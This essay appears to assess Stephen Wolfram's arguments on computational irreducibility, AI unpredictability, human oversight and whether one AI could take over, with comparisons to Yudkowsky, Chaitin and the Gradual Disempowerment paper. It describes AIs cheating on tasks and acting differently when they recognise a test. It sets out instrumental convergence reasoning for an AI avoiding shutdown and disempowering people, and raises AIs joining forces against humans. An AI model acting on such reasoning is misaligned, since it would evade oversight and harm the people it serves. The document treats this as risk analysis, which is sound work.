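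In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Minai (2025) reaches a conclusion close to Wolfram's with a different argument. Minai argues that a generally intelligent agent needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning to be useful, and that the same abilities would let it deceive, disobey and unlearn its good behaviour. In Minai's view, the best people can hope for is an agent whose behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. But being able to do harm doesn't make an agent likely to do it, so we can't infer from this argument how often things will go wrong. The standard may also be too low for AI. If AIs took a billion actions a day and 99.9999 percent were acceptable, 1,000 a day would still be unacceptable.

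### Living with AIs as with the weather

Wolfram expects people to live with AIs much as they live with nature. Nobody fully understands or controls the weather, but people can predict some of it and build houses that withstand most of it. He thinks a future science of AI behaviour may look more like psychology than physics. He expects surprises, perhaps even "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age", and says people will have to arrange civilisation so that these don't fundamentally matter.

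The comparison leaves out one advantage that people have with AI. Weather is hard to forecast partly because nobody can measure its present state exactly, and small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives a standard formula for how long a forecast of such a system stays useful:

$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

Here *ε* is the error in the first measurement, *δ* is the largest error the forecaster will accept, *λ* is the rate at which errors grow, and *C* is a constant. Because of the logarithm, measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast only by a fixed amount, log(10)/*λ*. But the developers of an AI have an exact copy of its program, so they can run it on a given input and see what it does before anything depends on the result. Irreducibility doesn't prevent that, because it only means that they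 have to run the program to find out.

Such trials can't include every situation the AI will meet later, and an AI that recognises a trial may behave differently in it. Ganguly also argues, with only a sketch of a proof, that no reasoning system can work out for every chaotic environment how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. This argument leaves open whether a system could do so for a particular environment.

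Wolfram compares AI to nature, which has wiped out most of the species that ever lived and, he grants, could wipe out humanity too. He expects AIs to be less predictable to people than nature is, because people's ancestors had billions of years to adapt to nature, while AIs are new. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy starts from similar limits on prediction and control and concludes that people should not build superintelligence. Irreducibility can't settle whether Wolfram's calmer attitude or Yampolskiy's is right, because a disaster that nobody can rule out could be very unlikely or quite likely.

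### Unpredictable in principle, or not yet understood

Some AI behaviour may be impossible to predict in principle, and some is unpredictable only because nobody understands it yet. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, as with the language model that slips a new axiom into a proof.

Probably nobody could have predicted which axiom the model would choose, or in which proof. But that doesn't show that its behaviour is irreducible, because there may be a shortcut nobody has found. Wolfram (2026) said in a livestream that progress in understanding the foundations of language models "has not been fast", so at least some of the uncertainty may come from how little people know so far.

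Wolfram says that AIs try to reach a result as quickly as possible, because their training rewards this, and will cheat if they can. This makes it possible to predict that a model will sometimes take an unintended shortcut, even without knowing when or how.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If the block works, Claude can't act on real websites during those tests, whatever it tries to do. Anthropic doesn't need to predict Claude's behaviour to prevent those actions, but it also can't use the tests to learn how Claude behaves on the live internet.

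### Human oversight

Wolfram's remarks in 2026 emphasized human responsibility more than prediction. In May, Wolfram (2026) said that in a serious software company, the person who reviews a code change is responsible for making sure it works, even if AI helped write it. He had taken the same view of scientific papers in January, saying that researchers can use whatever tools they like, but a human "has to be responsible for what's there".

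Wolfram's remarks about human leaders imply that a human reviewer can't guarantee a good result either. But a reviewer can notice and correct mistakes, which is the kind of patching he feared an autonomous system would lack. This works only if the reviewer is paying attention, and Wolfram thinks trouble starts when people expect the AI to get things right. He guesses that people lazily follow an AI's suggestions much more often than they connect an AI directly to the controls.

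Wolfram thinks common sense is enough for some decisions. If flipping a switch moves $100 million, it is worth spending $50,000 on a person's time to decide which way to flip it, even if an AI would do it for a dollar. Autonomous weapons are harder because the decisions may come too fast for people. Self-driving taxis can have remote drivers ready to take over, but he recalls a recent incident in which the traffic lights failed and more cars were in trouble than the drivers could handle.

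## Why Wolfram doubts that one AI could take over

Wolfram argues in the 2023 essay that no AI can stay on top for good because no program can be best at everything. He uses the term "apex intelligence" for what many people who worry about AI imagine, a single system that improves itself until nothing can stop it. *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) makes a separate point, that irreducibility limits AIs just as it limits people. Wolfram was writing about research, but if he is right, an AI that planned to take over couldn't foresee everything that might go wrong with its plan either.

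### What neural networks failed to predict

Wolfram tested whether neural networks could find shortcuts through processes that look irreducible. In one experiment, he trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million pictures of a cellular automaton running on a row of 64 cells. The network had to predict the bottom half of each picture from the top half. It got the simple regions right. In the complicated regions, its predictions were often "vaguely right" but wrong in detail, and they got worse and worse after the first small error.

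Wolfram got a similar result with the three-body problem, which is to work out how three masses move under one another's gravity. A network trained on many solutions did fairly well on simple orbits and worse on complicated ones.

These failures are weaker evidence of irreducibility than they seem, because a network can also fail on something perfectly predictable. Wolfram counts the three-body result as further evidence that the problem is irreducible, but one network he trained failed on a sine curve, which describes motion as simple as that of a weight on a spring. Given part of the curve, it couldn't continue the rest. Longer training hardly helped, and larger networks helped only somewhat. The cellular automaton network was also trained on very few of the possible cases. Even if each cell has only two colours, a row of 64 cells can start in 2⁶⁴ ways, so 32 million examples cover at most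 about one in 600 billion of them.

Wolfram presents the experiments as a beginning. He says that better engineering could dramatically improve the results and might even change his "big-picture" conclusions. He adds that an AI that can run the automaton's rule will predict everything, though with a lot of computation. Today's AI agents routinely write and run programs, so they can do this, but if the rule is irreducible, they can't get the answer much faster than by running it.

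Probably no AI will foresee everything, but Wolfram's discussion of proteins suggests that one may not need to. Neural networks predict the shapes of many proteins well, and he suspects this is partly because biologists care about the general shape, not the exact position of every atom. He thinks AI can be very useful wherever an "80%" answer is good enough. An AI trying to gain power could often manage with rough predictions too, especially if it could change its plan along the way.

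### Winning without knowing the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. He has long used chess to explain how someone can predict a result without predicting the steps. If he played Garry Kasparov, he couldn't predict Kasparov's moves, because if he could, he would play as well as Kasparov. But he could confidently predict that he would lose.

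Chess ratings turn this into a formula. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the Elo system gives that player an expected score per game (counting a draw as half a win) of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

The formula gives 0.91 for a lead of 400 points and 0.99 for a lead of 800, without using any information about openings or positions. In Wolfram's terms, the result of a very uneven match is a pocket of reducibility, even if the moves are irreducible.

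Kasparov can't foresee the whole game either, because there are too many possible games for any person or computer to examine. He wins because he sees further than his opponents and judges positions better. Irreducibility would limit a powerful AI in the same way, but it limits people too, so it doesn't by itself give them an advantage. It might help them if a takeover needed a long plan in which every step had to go right, but it would help much less if the AI could recover from mistakes.

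Chess is an imperfect comparison because both players start with the same pieces, while people start with most of the resources, including the power stations, the armies and the computers that AIs run on. Even a beginner can beat a grandmaster if given enough extra pieces. How much control over these resources people hand to AIs probably matters more than how well an AI can predict the world. The comparison also assumes that an AI would be trying to win, as Kasparov is, and Yudkowsky's critics can ask why it would be.

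### No best program, but possibly a winner

Wolfram argues that no system can ever be "best at everything", because for any achievement, some program in the computational universe will exceed it. He calls this a core result of metabiology, a field that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin founded to study evolution as a random walk through possible programs.

In Chaitin's model, an organism is a program that calculates a whole number and stops, and its fitness is the size of that number. A random mutation changes the program, and the mutant replaces the original if its number is larger. The model needs an "oracle" that can tell whether a mutant will ever stop, because no ordinary program can always tell. Since there is no largest whole number, a fitter organism is always possible. Chaitin proved that mutation can match the fittest program of *N* bits in at most roughly *N*³ steps, whereas blind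 trial and error takes roughly 2ᴺ.

Wolfram gives a simpler example with Turing machines. Whatever limit *T* someone sets on the number of steps, there is a machine that runs for longer and still halts:

$$\forall T\ \exists M:\quad T < t(M) < \infty$$

where *t*(*M*) is the number of steps machine *M* takes before halting. This is easy to prove, because a machine that counts to *T* + 1 and then stops will do. But that machine can't do anything except count. Nobody would expect it to outwit another AI, or to stop one from taking over.

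The machine *M* also depends on *T*, and the statement doesn't imply that anyone has built *M*. In any finite collection of machines that halt, at least one runs at least as long as all the others, just as the world has a tallest building even though someone could always build a taller one.

Limiting the size of the machines has the same effect. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers proved that a two-colour Turing machine with five states, started on a blank tape, either halts within 47,176,870 steps or runs for ever. One machine reaches that limit, so no machine of its size that halts can run longer. Real AIs are vastly larger, but their memory is also limited.

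Some achievements also have an upper limit. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses so well that no computer, however powerful, can beat them. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts on the standard 8 × 8 board is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and their program can always get at least a draw. So Wolfram's claim is true of achievements with no upper limit, such as running time, but not of every achievement.

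Perhaps he means only that no single system will be best at every task. That is more plausible, but one system could still be better than all its rivals on the problems that people and AIs actually face. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem of a certain kind, which seems to support the claim. But most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them.

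An AI wouldn't have to be best at everything to dominate people. People dominate other animals even though dogs have a better sense of smell and cheetahs run faster. The AI would only have to be sufficiently better than people and other AIs at whatever determines who gets their way.

A better program can't compete with the leading AI until someone finds it and runs it. If the only way to find it is a long search through the computational universe, irreducibility would protect the AI that is already ahead. The leading AI might also find the better program first and adopt it, or prevent anyone else from running it.

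Wolfram concedes some of this. He says an ecosystem of AIs may be the "inevitable final outcome", but that something else may happen in the shorter term. Companies currently tend to centralise AI, and he sees a danger that AI behaviour will become "unstabilized" without the balance that many different AIs would provide. He expects the centralisation to pass because he attributes it to present technology and commercial pressures, and thinks nothing about human-like AI requires it.

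He also thinks AIs may pick up a "drive to win" from people, who are the product of a long evolutionary struggle, and may turn it "against us". He hopes an AI constitution could weaken this drive until the AIs settle into equilibrium. He concedes a lot here, because if one AI wins in the short term, people may not survive to see the ecosystem.

It also weakens his claim that AIs have to get their goals from outside. An AI that learned to compete from human writing would have got that drive from outside, as he says, but nobody would have chosen to give it.

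### The debate with Yudkowsky

Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued about these questions for more than four hours in the podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (Machine Learning Street Talk, November 2024). According to the programme's summary, Wolfram accepts that there may be risks but questions whether AIs would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. Yudkowsky thinks even the phrase "AI risk" is too mild. MIRI (2025) quotes him as saying that if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk".

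Wolfram and Yudkowsky spent a long time discussing what it means for an AI to want something. Wolfram was wary of describing a program as if it were a person, since one can also explain what it does mechanically, step by step. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the AI having feelings. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent does, even if those moves also have a correct mechanical explanation.

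They also disagreed about whether an arbitrary goal would be lethal. Yudkowsky's case rests on what AI researchers call instrumental convergence:

1. Training may leave an AI with a goal that nobody intended.
2. For almost any goal, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off.
3. People use resources that the AI could use, and they might switch it off.
4. A sufficiently capable AI would therefore have a reason to remove people or take away their power, even if it had nothing against them.

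According to listeners who discussed the episode online, Wolfram accepted that AIs might well end up with unintended goals but didn't share the intuition that such goals would usually be deadly. One listener thought he pictured the possible goals as something like the possible shapes of mollusc shells, which are extremely varied and most of which have some place in nature.

That picture fits random programs better than it fits AI agents. Most random programs don't pursue anything, but developers train agents to get things done despite obstacles, and they keep the ones that succeed. But the second step is much stronger for an open-ended goal than for a limited one. An AI that wants as much computing power as possible has a reason to keep expanding, whereas one that wants to finish a tax return and then stop has very little reason to. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how open-ended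 the goals of trained AIs are, which irreducibility doesn't determine.

According to the listeners, Wolfram said at the end that he understood Yudkowsky's argument better and could be convinced, but that he couldn't think it all through on the spot. He also wanted Yudkowsky to work out the reasoning more exactly, because they had different intuitions.

Many listeners found the early hours frustrating. A blog post from the following day, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), judged that the two men "manage to find one another by the 4th hour". It also noted Wolfram's remark that he has long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that the universe is smarter too. This may explain some of his calm, but the universe isn't trying to get anything from him, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a system that is smarter than people and working towards something they don't want.

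### Whether many AIs would protect people

Even if Wolfram is right and the world ends up with many AIs and no overall winner, people might still do badly. Wolfram suggests that people may come to see AIs as something like the Greek gods, "duking it out among themselves" and sometimes affecting mortals. An ecosystem can also be stable without any particular species in it. The moa, giant flightless birds, died out within a couple of centuries of people settling in New Zealand, even though the hunters belonged to many separate groups.

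Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) recommend relying on many AIs in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. Like Wolfram, they use Gödel's and Turing's results to argue that nobody can fully align a sufficiently general AI with human values. They therefore want developers to encourage AIs with different, partly conflicting goals, so that the ones closer to human interests can hold back the rest. They argue that the probability of all the AIs turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

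That follows if the AIs are independent. If each of *n* AIs has probability *p* of turning harmful, then

$$P(\text{all harmful}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{at least one harmful}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of ten AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of turning harmful, the probability that all of them do is one in ten billion, but the probability that at least one does is 65 percent. Adding AIs lowers the first probability and raises the second. So the plan works only if the good AIs can stop a bad one in time. That may be possible with fraud, where banks can block payments and reverse some of them. It would be much harder with an engineered virus, since one release could be enough.

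The AIs may not be independent either. Many learn from much the same text, and some are copies of one model. If there is a 1 percent chance that they all share a dangerous flaw, adding more of them will never bring the probability of a joint failure below 1 percent.

To test their idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate questions that set human interests against other values. One question asked how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The debaters included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA and Grok. A human expert joined the debate and tried to change the models' opinions with provocative arguments. In a group of open models, two smaller ones, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had the role of disrupting the discussion. The researchers then measured how much each model's opinions changed and which participants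 had changed them.

They found that the open models held more diverse opinions, and that safety training had probably narrowed the range of the proprietary ones, with both good and bad effects. They also report that the proprietary models were easier to steer, which is hard to reconcile with their claim in the same paper that safety guardrails make these models resist changes of opinion. Human and AI troublemakers had different effects.

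These results show that models can disagree and influence one another, but they are only weak evidence that disagreement protects people. The measures concern what the models said in a debate, and winning a debate is very different from stopping another AI that has money or computers. One of the measures is also a poor guide to human safety. It adds agreement with human values (weighted 0.3) and with the good of ecosystems (weighted 0.2), and subtracts divergence from each. A proposal that was perfect for ecosystems and went halfway against human values would still get a positive score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05.

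Separate AIs might also join forces. Two AIs with different goals could both gain by getting people out of the way, so it isn't safe to assume that multiple AIs will keep one another in check.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that people could lose control even if AIs never joined forces and none of them sought power. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AIs can do the work more cheaply, competition will push each organisation to use them, and each will then have less reason to care what people want. People would still have votes and laws, but Kulveit and his co-authors expect these to weaken too, as AIs come to shape public opinion and companies use their wealth to influence the rules.

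In this scenario, the competition that Wolfram expects to keep AIs in balance pushes people aside. A company that refused to replace its staff with AI would lose business to one that did, and having more AI developers to buy from would only make the replacements cheaper.

States that get most of their money from oil offer a partial test of the argument, because they need less tax from their citizens. Many of them are autocratic, which fits. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still needed its people to extract it.
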